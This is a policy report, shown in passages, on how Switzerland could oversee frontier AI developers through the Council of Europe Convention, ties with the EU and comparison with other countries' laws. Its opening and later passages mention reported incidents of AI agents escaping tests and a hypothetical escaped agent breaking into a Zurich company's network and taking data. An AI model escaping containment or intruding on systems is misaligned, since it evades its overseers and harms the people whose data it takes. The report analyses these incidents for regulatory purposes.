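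That exception might apply to the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent that breaks into another organisation and takes personal data interferes with people's privacy. The Convention's wording seems to fit such an accident better than the AI Act's exception for "testing in real world conditions", because it depends on a test's possible effects rather than on how the developer planned the test. But even if the exception applied, the Convention would only require a state to have suitable measures in place. The most important state for these two companies is the United States, which has not ratified the Convention.

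Article 25 of the Convention also requires states to exchange relevant information about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This requirement covers even research that is otherwise exempt, and it could give Swiss and foreign authorities a reason to share warnings. But it does not oblige developers to tell any authority what has happened in their laboratories, so states can exchange only what they have learned by other means.

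The Convention's follow-up body is the Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined and the EU. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that it would interpret the Convention, monitor how members carry it out and perhaps develop shared expectations over time, but that it is not a court and cannot impose penalties. States outside the Council of Europe, such as Japan, would have to help pay for the monitoring if they joined, according to a Council of Europe note. The Conference could criticise Switzerland for weak supervision, but it could not inspect or fine a developer.

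### Signatures without ratifications

The Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. In September 2026, the Council of Europe's records showed only one ratification, by the EU. Some of the dates below come from *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

| Party | Signed | Ratified by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | Yes, on 15 May 2026 |
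| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No |
| Canada and Japan | 11 February 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | No |

The European Parliament approved the EU's decision by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. Britain and the United States, then under President Joe Biden, both signed on the first day, but neither had gone further two years later.

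The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification would count only towards the total of five. Because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, the three will probably have to come from the other 19 members, which include Britain, Norway and Switzerland. A Swiss ratification would therefore matter more than the country's size suggests.

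Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the Convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more parties had ratified on 30 September 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 January 2027. So in December 2026 the Convention is not in force anywhere, and the Conference of the Parties does not exist.

Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. According to Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments have little reason to hurry, since they can already claim credit for supporting human rights in AI, while ratification would bring domestic legislation and scrutiny by the Conference.

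The Convention could also enter into force without the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. The United States may never ratify it, and China did not take part in the negotiations. The Convention would still improve how its members' hospitals, courts and police use AI, but it would not help members find out what a laboratory in California or Hangzhou is building.

### Who could act against a frontier developer

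Swiss authorities have some powers over how people use frontier models. FINMA, the financial regulator, looks at AI risks when it supervises banks. The federal data protection commissioner can investigate how a company handles personal data. This can include a foreign developer, because the Data Protection Act also covers processing abroad that has effects in Switzerland. Data protection law probably gives Switzerland its strongest power over such a developer. But the commissioner would investigate whether the developer had a right to use someone's data, not whether its model could plan a cyberattack.

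If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Zurich company's network, no Swiss AI law would have required the developer to look for such behaviour beforehand, secure the test environment or inform the Swiss authorities of the escape. The company could sue for damages, but that, like any prosecution, would come after the break-in. OFCOM considers Swiss criminal law well suited to people who use AI to commit offences intentionally. It sees difficulties in separating the manufacturer's responsibility from the user's, particularly when nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its decision.

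The law firm Wenger Vieli's *Schweizer KI-Regulierung nimmt Form an* (2025) argues that existing law has hardly any tools against systemic risks, which it describes as risks of serious harm to whole societies or economies. This is one firm's brief remark in an article that otherwise welcomes the government's approach. But the remark is supported by OFCOM's comparison with the Convention, which found no general Swiss framework for assessing the risks of AI systems and no body to oversee one.

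The planned bill could close part of the gap. A duty to assess risks could in principle apply to a frontier developer that serves Swiss customers, and Wenger Vieli notes that the chosen approach leaves room for rules like the EU's, including bans. Yet the minimum version would limit the duty to public bodies and a small circle of companies, and give supervisors no power to issue orders. The government has announced no plan to make developers report incidents, open their models to official testers or appoint a representative in Switzerland. It is also unclear who would oversee frontier developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026* mentions plans to consider a larger federal office for coordinating AI policy, but such an office could coordinate ministries without having the skills or legal powers needed to examine a frontier model.

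The platform bill shows that Switzerland can write rules for large foreign technology companies. Under the government's plans, companies such as Google and Facebook would have to be more open about their services, analyse and reduce the risks to minors, and have a contact point in Switzerland. It is easy to imagine a similar law for frontier developers, but the bill's history suggests why one might be slow to appear. According to *Plattformgesetz*, an article on the media news site Persoenlich.com, the Federal Council temporarily held the bill back during a tariff dispute with the United States to avoid giving the Trump administration a target. A frontier law would also mostly affect American companies.

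Members of all six parliamentary groups have submitted motions asking the Federal Council to work for international minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models at the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027. The Federal Council is willing to accept the motions, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, but the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, has yet to vote on them. The motions concern diplomacy and would not give any Swiss authority new powers over developers.

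### The case for restraint

The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the February 2025 decision and argued, correctly, that existing laws can already deal with many questions about AI. OFCOM found that patent law needs no change for now and that Swiss liability law lets courts reach fair results in individual cases. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because courts cannot repair the worst harms, such as a biological attack, by awarding compensation afterwards.

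Rösti puts more weight on innovation. According to Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, he believes that strict rules would hold back technical progress and harm Switzerland as a place for research, so companies should bear much of the responsibility. He would like the industry to certify companies that follow good practice, and he thinks the UN should propose minimal international governance. Certification could help customers choose between suppliers. But developers can decline to take part, as Meta did with the EU's Code of Practice, and if certification were the only measure, a developer that declined would have no duties.

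The worry about costs also applies mainly to broad rules. A Swiss copy of the AI Act would affect every manufacturer that puts AI into a medical device or a machine, while a law on frontier models would affect very few companies, most of them abroad. Swiss start-ups would have no paperwork to complete, but they could suffer if developers responded by keeping their models out of Switzerland.

That possibility is a better reason for caution. Switzerland has about nine million inhabitants, and a developer would lose far less revenue by leaving its market than by leaving the EU's. A Swiss threat to ban a model would therefore put little pressure on developers, and the ban would mostly hurt Swiss users. Separate Swiss duties might also add little to the protection that Switzerland already gets through the Brussels effect.

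There is also a case for waiting. Wenger Vieli thought in 2025 that a late start could let Switzerland learn from the AI Act. The Commission's cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may soon show whether the Act covers accidents during internal tests, which would be useful to know before copying it. But the justice ministry is writing the Swiss bill now. If the bill leaves out frontier models, closing the gap would probably require another law and several more years.

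Regulatory restraint can also leave Switzerland without safety information, a drawback missing from the arguments about innovation. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to share the incident reports it receives with the Swiss government. If the Commission recalled a dangerous model, Swiss authorities might have to decide quickly whether to warn hospitals and banks that use it, without having seen the evidence. They could get much of that information without regulating developers themselves, but only if the EU agreed to share it.

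## Which legal ties could connect Swiss and EU oversight?

Switzerland and the EU have more than a hundred bilateral agreements, none of which deals with the supervision of AI models, but some existing rules could be relevant. Under the Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA), each side accepts the other's product certificates. A competition agreement lets Swiss and EU investigators exchange evidence, and the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators. In its 2025 overview, OFCOM singled out the MRA as the tie that needs attention. That focus makes sense for Swiss exporters, but the rules on sharing evidence matter more for frontier models.

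### What the MRA does for products that contain AI

The MRA lists 20 product sectors and, by OFCOM's figures, covers about two thirds of the trade in industrial products between Switzerland and the EU by value. The riskier products in these sectors need a conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that the product meets the rules before anyone may sell it. Under the MRA, a recognised Swiss body can assess a Swiss manufacturer's lifts once, under Swiss rules, and both markets accept the result. Without the MRA, the manufacturer would need separate assessments for Switzerland and the EU.

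The arrangement depends on the two sides having equivalent rules. According to *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), a legal analysis by Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice, whenever the EU substantially revises its rules in a covered sector, Switzerland has to adapt its own law and the two sides have to update the relevant chapter of the agreement. If either step is not completed, recognition can lapse.

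The AI Act is such a revision for 12 of the 20 sectors, including machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and motor vehicles. It affects products in these sectors that contain AI and already need an assessment by an independent body, and classes them as high-risk. For example, a Swiss company might make an industrial saw with a camera system that stops the blade when a hand comes close. Under the EU's amendments of July 2026, the high-risk duties for products will apply from August 2028. The Swiss body's assessment of the saw will then no longer be enough, and a body in the EU will have to assess the camera system as well. The company will also need an authorised representative in the EU, and the importer's address will have to appear on the packaging.

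Switzerland could avoid this by first aligning its product rules with those of the AI Act and then agreeing with the EU to extend the MRA to them. The Bundesamt für Justiz states that recognition would begin only with the updated agreement.

The first step is politically awkward. In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, the business federation economiesuisse asks for Swiss rules compatible with the EU's to avoid new trade barriers, but it also rejects regulation modelled on the AI Act. For the 12 product sectors, these two demands conflict because the EU grants recognition only for equivalent rules. Switzerland could perhaps satisfy both by copying the Act's requirements for those products and leaving out the rest. The resulting law would be much smaller than a Swiss AI Act and would not cover frontier models.

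### Why the MRA does not fit frontier models

An agreement on recognising assessments would have nothing to apply to in the case of general-purpose models. The AI Act does not require an independent body to certify these models before they go on sale, so there is no certificate that a Swiss body could issue in place of an EU one. A provider such as OpenAI or Mistral evaluates its own model, documents the result and puts the model on the market, and the AI Office can ask questions at any time afterwards.

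Switzerland and the EU could in theory agree that the EU will accept a Swiss authority's decisions on frontier models. But Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties for general-purpose models. French and German authorities can ask the Commission to act against a developer, but they cannot enforce these duties themselves, so Switzerland would be asking for a role that no member state has. The Commission also has a good reason to refuse, because a developer could choose whichever authority it expected to be more lenient, and the Commission would have to accept that authority's decision.

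Extending the MRA would not bring frontier models under supervision indirectly either. If a Swiss manufacturer built a diagnostic device on an American model, the assessment would cover the device and its intended medical use. It might reveal that the model gives poor answers about rare diseases, but the assessors would not test whether the model can plan a cyberattack, and they would have no right to the developer's training records.

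Swiss specialists could still take part in EU testing by a simpler route, because Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A Swiss researcher appointed this way would work for the Commission under EU law, and Switzerland would not be recognising or supervising anything. But it would gain people who know how the AI Office tests models, which would be useful to a country without an AI institute.

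### How medical devices lost recognition

The case of medical devices shows that matching technical rules do not guarantee mutual recognition. The EU adopted new rules for medical devices in 2017, and Switzerland passed matching legislation. The MRA chapter on medical devices needed an update when the EU rules took effect on 26 May 2021, but the EU refused. It wanted Switzerland to settle how the two sides would adopt new EU law and resolve disputes across their market agreements, and had no complaint about Swiss safety standards. The Federal Council broke off negotiations on these issues the same day.

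Swiss manufacturers have since had to appoint a representative in the EU and have their devices assessed by a body there. They will have to do the same for AI components. The Bundesamt für Justiz warned that machinery, construction products and toys could follow as the EU revised its rules for them.

A frontier AI arrangement modelled on the MRA could also collapse over immigration or state aid, even if Swiss and EU officials fully agreed on how to evaluate a model for biological risks. This would do more damage in AI oversight than in trade, because a manufacturer that loses recognition can pay for another assessment, while an authority that stops receiving warnings about a dangerous model may not find out about the danger.

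In 2021, Switzerland went on accepting EU certificates for medical devices, without getting anything in return, to protect the supply to hospitals. It did so under its own law, without a treaty. Parliament could do something similar for AI models, for instance by requiring a Swiss authority to decide promptly whether to order a model's withdrawal when the Commission has ordered its developer to withdraw it from the EU market. Such a law would get around Switzerland's weak bargaining position, because the developer would already have lost the larger market. However, the Swiss authority would be acting on a published decision without the evidence behind it, and Swiss courts might want more before upholding a ban.

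### The state of the Swiss–EU package

The package of agreements that Switzerland calls Bilaterals III is supposed to end the wider dispute. Swiss President Guy Parmelin and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed it on 2 March 2026. According to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* (2026), it updates several existing agreements, including the MRA and those on the free movement of persons and on land and air transport. It also adds new ones on electricity, health and food safety. The European Parliament gave its consent on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, still has to conclude the agreements.

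Switzerland is moving more slowly. On 29 September the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026). After about 22 hours of debate, it approved the part that updates existing agreements (Bulleri, *Ständerat heisst alle Bundesbeschlüsse im Stabilisierungspaket gut*, 2026). It also toughened the rules on referendums and immigration (Le News, *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026), so the National Council has to debate a changed text.

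The most important open question is what kind of referendum will follow. The Federal Council proposed an optional one, which takes place only if opponents collect enough signatures and is decided by a simple majority of voters. In November, the National Council's committee on political institutions recommended a mandatory vote requiring a majority of both the people and the cantons, according to *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III* (Meier, 2026). Two days later the foreign policy committee, which leads on the package, opposed requiring a majority of the cantons, according to *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket* (2026). The choice could decide the outcome, because requiring a majority of the cantons would give small rural cantons, which tend to be sceptical of the EU, the same weight as Zurich.

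Switzerland will probably not vote on the EU treaty package before 2028. *EU-Vertragspaket*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the Council of States has set aside no time in the winter session to resolve its differences with the National Council. The last possible voting date in 2027 is in June, because of the federal elections that autumn, and parliament will finish too late for it. OFCOM estimated in early 2025 that the two sides could extend the MRA to AI only once the package was in force, in 2028 at the earliest, which now looks like the best case. Swiss exporters should expect at least some double assessment after August 2028.

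None of the agreements in the package covers AI models. It touches AI in smaller ways:

- It removes the obstacle to updating the MRA, which could later include the AI Act's product rules.
- It gives Switzerland a say in preparing new EU law in the sectors it covers, though no vote. Oversight of general-purpose models is not one of those sectors.
- It provides for regular high-level meetings between Switzerland and the EU, where ministers could raise AI safety.
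- A separate agreement, already provisionally in force with effect from January 2025, lets Swiss institutions take part in the research programme Horizon Europe and in Digital Europe, which funds AI projects. Joint projects build working relationships, but they give no authority access to a developer's files.

The package might also make another refusal to update the MRA, like the one in 2021, less likely. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute in a covered sector, either can take it to a joint arbitral tribunal, which must ask the EU's Court of Justice whenever it needs an interpretation of EU law. Switzerland could therefore take such a refusal to arbitration, which it could not do in 2021.

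Critics think the same arrangements would weaken Swiss self-government. Swissinfo's *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package* (2026) reports that Hannes Germann of the right-wing Swiss People's Party complained that Switzerland would let outsiders write much of its law and even pay them for it. Beat Rieder of the Centre Party argued that adopting future EU rules threatens Swiss democracy.

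Their objection would be especially strong if anyone tried to add frontier models to the list of covered sectors. The Commission can change parts of the AI Act on its own, and the Bundesamt für Justiz noted that the Act's content could therefore change quickly. Switzerland would have to follow changes that even the European Parliament had not voted on in the usual way. But AI changes so fast that a rule that needs approval from two parliaments, and perhaps a referendum, may be out of date before it applies. There is no obvious way to satisfy both concerns, so it seems wise to look for ties that do not require Switzerland to adopt the Act.

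### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, Switzerland's partners in the European Free Trade Association, have chosen a closer tie to the EU. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), through which they adopt EU single-market law without being EU members. Swiss voters rejected joining the EEA in December 1992, with 50.3% against, and Switzerland has negotiated with the EU sector by sector since then.

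EU law doesn't apply automatically in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the three EEA states outside the EU. A Joint Committee of the EU and the three states must first add each act to the EEA Agreement, and national parliaments may then have to approve or implement it. This can be quick, as with the EU's data protection regulation, which began to apply in the EU in May 2018 and in the three states that July. The AI Act has taken longer. The EU adopted it in 2024 and marked it as relevant to the EEA, but the Joint Committee had still not incorporated it by autumn 2025. Norway's government put a draft law to consultation in summer 2025 without waiting for the Committee, and aimed to bring the Act into Norwegian law in 2026.

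The exclusive power that makes the MRA a poor fit is also likely to complicate oversight through the EEA. There, the EFTA Surveillance Authority in Brussels, rather than the Commission, normally supervises companies in the three states, because their constitutions limit how much power they may hand to an organisation they do not belong to. The three states and the EU therefore have to decide whether the AI Office or the Surveillance Authority would deal with a frontier model developer in Oslo. In financial supervision, EU agencies prepare a draft, and the Surveillance Authority adopts it as a formal decision for the three states. The AI Office could supply drafts in the same way, so that the Surveillance Authority, which is small, would not have to build its own team of model testers.

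Incorporation would change little for frontier developers, which already have these duties because they sell in the EU. Norway would gain access to the relevant EU committees, which officials from the three states usually attend without a vote, and to the information shared there. Switzerland has no such access. The EEA example suggests that a country outside the EU can get fairly close to EU oversight but must adopt the whole Act in return, and Switzerland has declined to do that.

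### Sharing evidence

The AI Act allows EU authorities to share information with countries that don't have the same law. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets, source code and the documents that frontier developers submit. But it also permits the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in third countries. The exchange must be necessary and respect international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

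An arrangement under the article could provide much of what Switzerland lacks. The AI Office could tell the Swiss government which incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had reported and whether any had affected Swiss computers. Before a recall, it could explain what was wrong with the model. The article does not require Switzerland to adopt the AI Act or an equivalent.

However, Article 78 only permits the Commission to share information, so the Commission could always decline. The article also refers to regulatory authorities, and it is unclear which Swiss body would qualify. The data protection commissioner and FINMA regulate only their own fields. The Federal Office for Cybersecurity could make good use of a warning about an AI agent that breaks into networks, but it mainly advises and assists. OFCOM writes AI policy but does not supervise AI developers. Before it could sign a useful arrangement,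 Switzerland would have to name a recipient, give it a legal basis for handling the material and ensure that freedom of information requests could not expose developers' secrets. The planned Swiss bill would be a natural place to do this, even if it contains nothing else on frontier models.

Sharing personal data should be a smaller problem. The records of an escaped agent may well contain names, messages and passwords from the computers it entered. The Commission has recognised Swiss data protection as adequate since 2000 and confirmed this in January 2024, so personal data can flow from the EU to Switzerland without extra safeguards. The Bundesamt für Justiz notes that the decision does not cover transfers for criminal prosecution, so police would need another channel.

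Swiss companies already have one small legal tie to EU oversight. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer is breaking the Act. A Zurich firm that sells such a system in the EU seems to qualify. These complaints give the AI Office information, but the Swiss government receives none in return.

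### The competition agreement as a model

An agreement in force since December 2014 lets Switzerland and the EU share companies' confidential information in competition cases. Under it, the European Commission and the Swiss Competition Commission notify each other of cases that affect the other side's important interests. They can also coordinate their investigations, for example by searching a cartel's offices in both jurisdictions on the same morning.

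The two competition authorities can also send each other evidence they have obtained if the company concerned consents. Without consent, they can do so only if both are investigating the same or related conduct. The recipient may use the evidence only for competition enforcement in that matter, and not to punish individuals. Switzerland had to add rules on the exchange to its Cartel Act, which requires the Competition Commission to hear a company that refuses consent before sending its data abroad.

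The EU and Switzerland signed their competition agreement in May 2013, when the EU was already refusing to open more of its market to Switzerland until they had settled the institutional questions. That condition did not apply to the competition agreement, presumably because it opened no market and helped both authorities. An agreement on AI evidence would be similar in both respects. The EU and Switzerland could therefore try to negotiate one without waiting for a referendum on the package in 2028, although a Swiss rejection might make the two sides less willing to cooperate.

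However, copying the text would not work for AI. The condition that both sides investigate the same conduct is easy to meet in competition law, where their rules and their authorities' powers are similar. But no Swiss authority could open an investigation parallel to the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, because Swiss law contains no duty that the two companies might have broken. An AI agreement would need a different condition, such as a risk to people or infrastructure in the other jurisdiction.

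The competition agreement also bars each authority from passing on what a company disclosed in a leniency application unless the company agrees, since fewer companies would confess if doing so in the EU led to a fine in Switzerland. A developer's incident report to the AI Office resembles such a confession, but the same protection would withhold the information Switzerland needs most. A better rule might let the AI Office pass on the facts of an incident but forbid the Swiss side to base a penalty on them. Swiss hospitals and power companies would then be warned, and developers would lose little because Switzerland currently has no penalties under AI law.

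### What Swiss criminal law forbids

The EU may also need evidence from Switzerland. Google has one of its largest research sites outside the United States in Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in the city. If the Commission wanted to question an engineer there about a failed safety test, two articles of the Swiss Criminal Code would be obstacles.

Article 271 punishes anyone who carries out a public authority's tasks for a foreign state on Swiss territory without authorisation. Typical examples are formally questioning a witness and seizing files. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine, and it can apply to a private lawyer as well as a visiting official. Article 273 sets a similar penalty for spying out business secrets for a foreign authority or company, or handing them over to one.

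The Bundesamt für Justiz noted that Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code could conflict with the AI Act. A Swiss developer's authorised representative in the EU has to answer the AI Office's requests. The analysis leaves open whether the representative would commit an offence by passing on documents held in Switzerland without Swiss permission when they should have gone through a Swiss authority.

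The seriousness of the problem depends on whose information is involved. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Department of Justice. According to the court, a holder may give a foreign authority material it can freely dispose of, but non-public information identifying third parties must go through official channels. On this view, a developer could probably send the AI Office its own safety evaluation, but sending the logs of an agent that had read a customer's e-mails would be riskier. Article 273 has a similar effect in practice, because a company can generally release its own secrets but not those of its customers or chip suppliers.

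The official route is difficult because treaties between states cover help in criminal cases, whereas the AI Act's fines are administrative, and no agreement sets out how a Swiss authority should handle a request from the AI Office. A developer might then have to choose between a fine in the EU for an incomplete answer and prosecution in Switzerland for a complete one. The federal government can prevent this conflict in individual cases by granting an authorisation under Article 271. It could also settle the matter in the same agreement that lets Switzerland receive evidence, offering access to researchers in Zurich in return. That might interest an AI Office that has struggled to find out what happens inside laboratories in California.

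### Apertus, a Swiss model under EU rules

Switzerland could test these arrangements on Apertus, a general-purpose model that the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The three institutions published the weights, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the training data under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model.

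According to the developers' technical report, they trained both versions on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token gives, for the larger one:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 63% of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The smaller version used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7% of the threshold. Both exceed 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission's guidelines generally treat a text-generating model as general-purpose, so the AI Act's lighter duties can apply to both.

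| EU duty | Does it apply to Apertus? | Who could check? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | The AI Office |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | The AI Office, and any reader can compare it with the published methods |
| Technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that use the model | No, because the model is open-source | Nobody has to, but the technical report is public |
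| Authorised representative in the EU | No, for the same reason | Nobody |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity under Article 55 | No, unless the Commission designates the model | The AI Office, after a designation |

The first two rows assume that the universities placed Apertus on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", which is debatable for a free model from public institutions. The developers nevertheless published a training summary in the EU's format and removed pages from their data if the website's owner had later blocked AI crawlers. Swiss law did not require the summary, so Apertus is a modest case of the Brussels effect in a country that chose not to copy the Act.

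No Swiss authority appears in the last column. The data protection commissioner could look into personal data in the training set, but no federal authority is responsible for checking how the developers handled copyright opt-outs under EU law or whether the model is safe. Companies that adapt Apertus are also mostly free of the Act's duties for model providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the larger version of Apertus, that would be about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

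A successor could easily reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, either with about 111 billion parameters and the same data or with the existing 70-billion-parameter design and about 24 trillion tokens. The universities would then have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative and take on the duties of Article 55, whether or not they published the weights. The model would still be far behind the leading American and Chinese models.

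The AI Office could download and test such a model without asking anyone in Switzerland. It would need the universities' cooperation to get the training records on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano or internal reports about a security breach there, and a Swiss authorisation too if the records identified outside users. The Swiss government could probably get the same records just by asking, because the universities belong to the federal state. But it would have neither ownership nor a law to rely on if it wanted records from a private laboratory in Zurich.

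## Where do national rules diverge, and which differences block cooperation?

Switzerland and Britain have no rules for frontier developers, and Japan's AI law carries no penalties. South Korea and China have binding rules of very different kinds, and three American states have passed laws aimed mainly at the largest developers. A developer can cope with most of these differences by following the strictest rule or paying for extra paperwork. Secrecy laws are a more serious problem because they can stop a developer from answering a foreign regulator. Some authorities also have no clear power to pass a warning abroad.

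### The rules side by side

OFCOM (BAKOM in German) compared 20 countries as background for the Swiss decision. Its *Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024) found that no approach was clearly winning and that very few binding rules existed outside the EU. California then became the first American state to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois followed.

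The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Both reserve most duties for "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on these two.

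The entries for South Korea come from its AI Basic Act and the decree that implements it, those for Japan from its AI Promotion Act, and those for China mainly from its 2023 interim measures on generative AI.

| Jurisdiction | Developers covered | What they publish | What goes to the authority | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
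| EU | All general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Summary of training content | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; documentation on request | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Outside evaluators for very capable models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Switzerland | No frontier rules | – | – | – | – | – | – |
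| California | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Voluntary | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of owners and a fee | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
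| Illinois | Modelled on California | As in California, plus audit information | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Every year from 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier law | – | Models for testing, by voluntary agreement | – | – | – | – |
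| South Korea | Safety duties from 10²⁶ FLOP | Notices and labels for generative AI | Results of risk management | No fixed deadline | Not required | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period | January 2026 |
| Japan | AI businesses in general | – | Cooperation with government inquiries | – | – | None | September 2025 |
| China | Generative AI services open to the public; no compute threshold | Labels on AI-generated content | Security assessment and registration of the algorithm | Usually 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents | Assessment before launch | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | August 2023 |

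The safety framework in the American laws is a document explaining how a developer finds and reduces catastrophic risks. California and New York define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. These laws do not cover a model that treats thousands of job applicants unfairly, while EU law also protects fundamental rights. Chinese rules focus much more on the content a service provides to the public.

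Penalties vary even more than scope. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the EU's maximum penalty is more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York originally planned maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but has reduced them to $1 million and $3 million.

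### Could Washington override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws. President Trump has tried to restrain the states without one. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws must give way to federal rules.

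Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor any agency can cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is on the other side of the debate and praised the White House's legislative plan in March, likewise places the authority to pre-empt state law with Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

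The usual argument for a single federal law is that companies cannot work under 50 sets of rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) that a growing patchwork could cost America its lead. The argument is fairly strong for laws on chatbots or recruitment software, which vary a good deal from state to state, but weaker for laws on frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state frontier AI laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice.

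Congress has not decided whether to override state AI laws. The Senate has rejected a broad ban on them, 99 to 1. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, but let them regulate its use. In exchange, large frontier developers would have faced an independent audit every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, would have supervised them. These federal rules would have been stricter than those of any of the three states.

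Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar new state obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. But the Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A federal law in 2027 would therefore need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

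A federal law could let foreign authorities deal with one American supervisor that has legal powers, instead of dealing, as they do now, with an emergency services office in California, a financial regulator in New York and an emergency management agency in Illinois. Under Trahan's version, they would probably still need the state authorities too, because stricter state laws would survive. Any arrangement made with a state before Congress decides might lapse if a federal law removed the duties it depends on.

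### One model under nine sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $200 million in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offers it everywhere. That amount of compute is three times the EU threshold but 30% of California's.

- In the EU, the model falls into the category with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, publish a summary of its training content and have its technical documentation ready. If it is based abroad, it must appoint a representative. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since 3% of its revenue is only $6 million, the higher limit of €15 million applies to fines.
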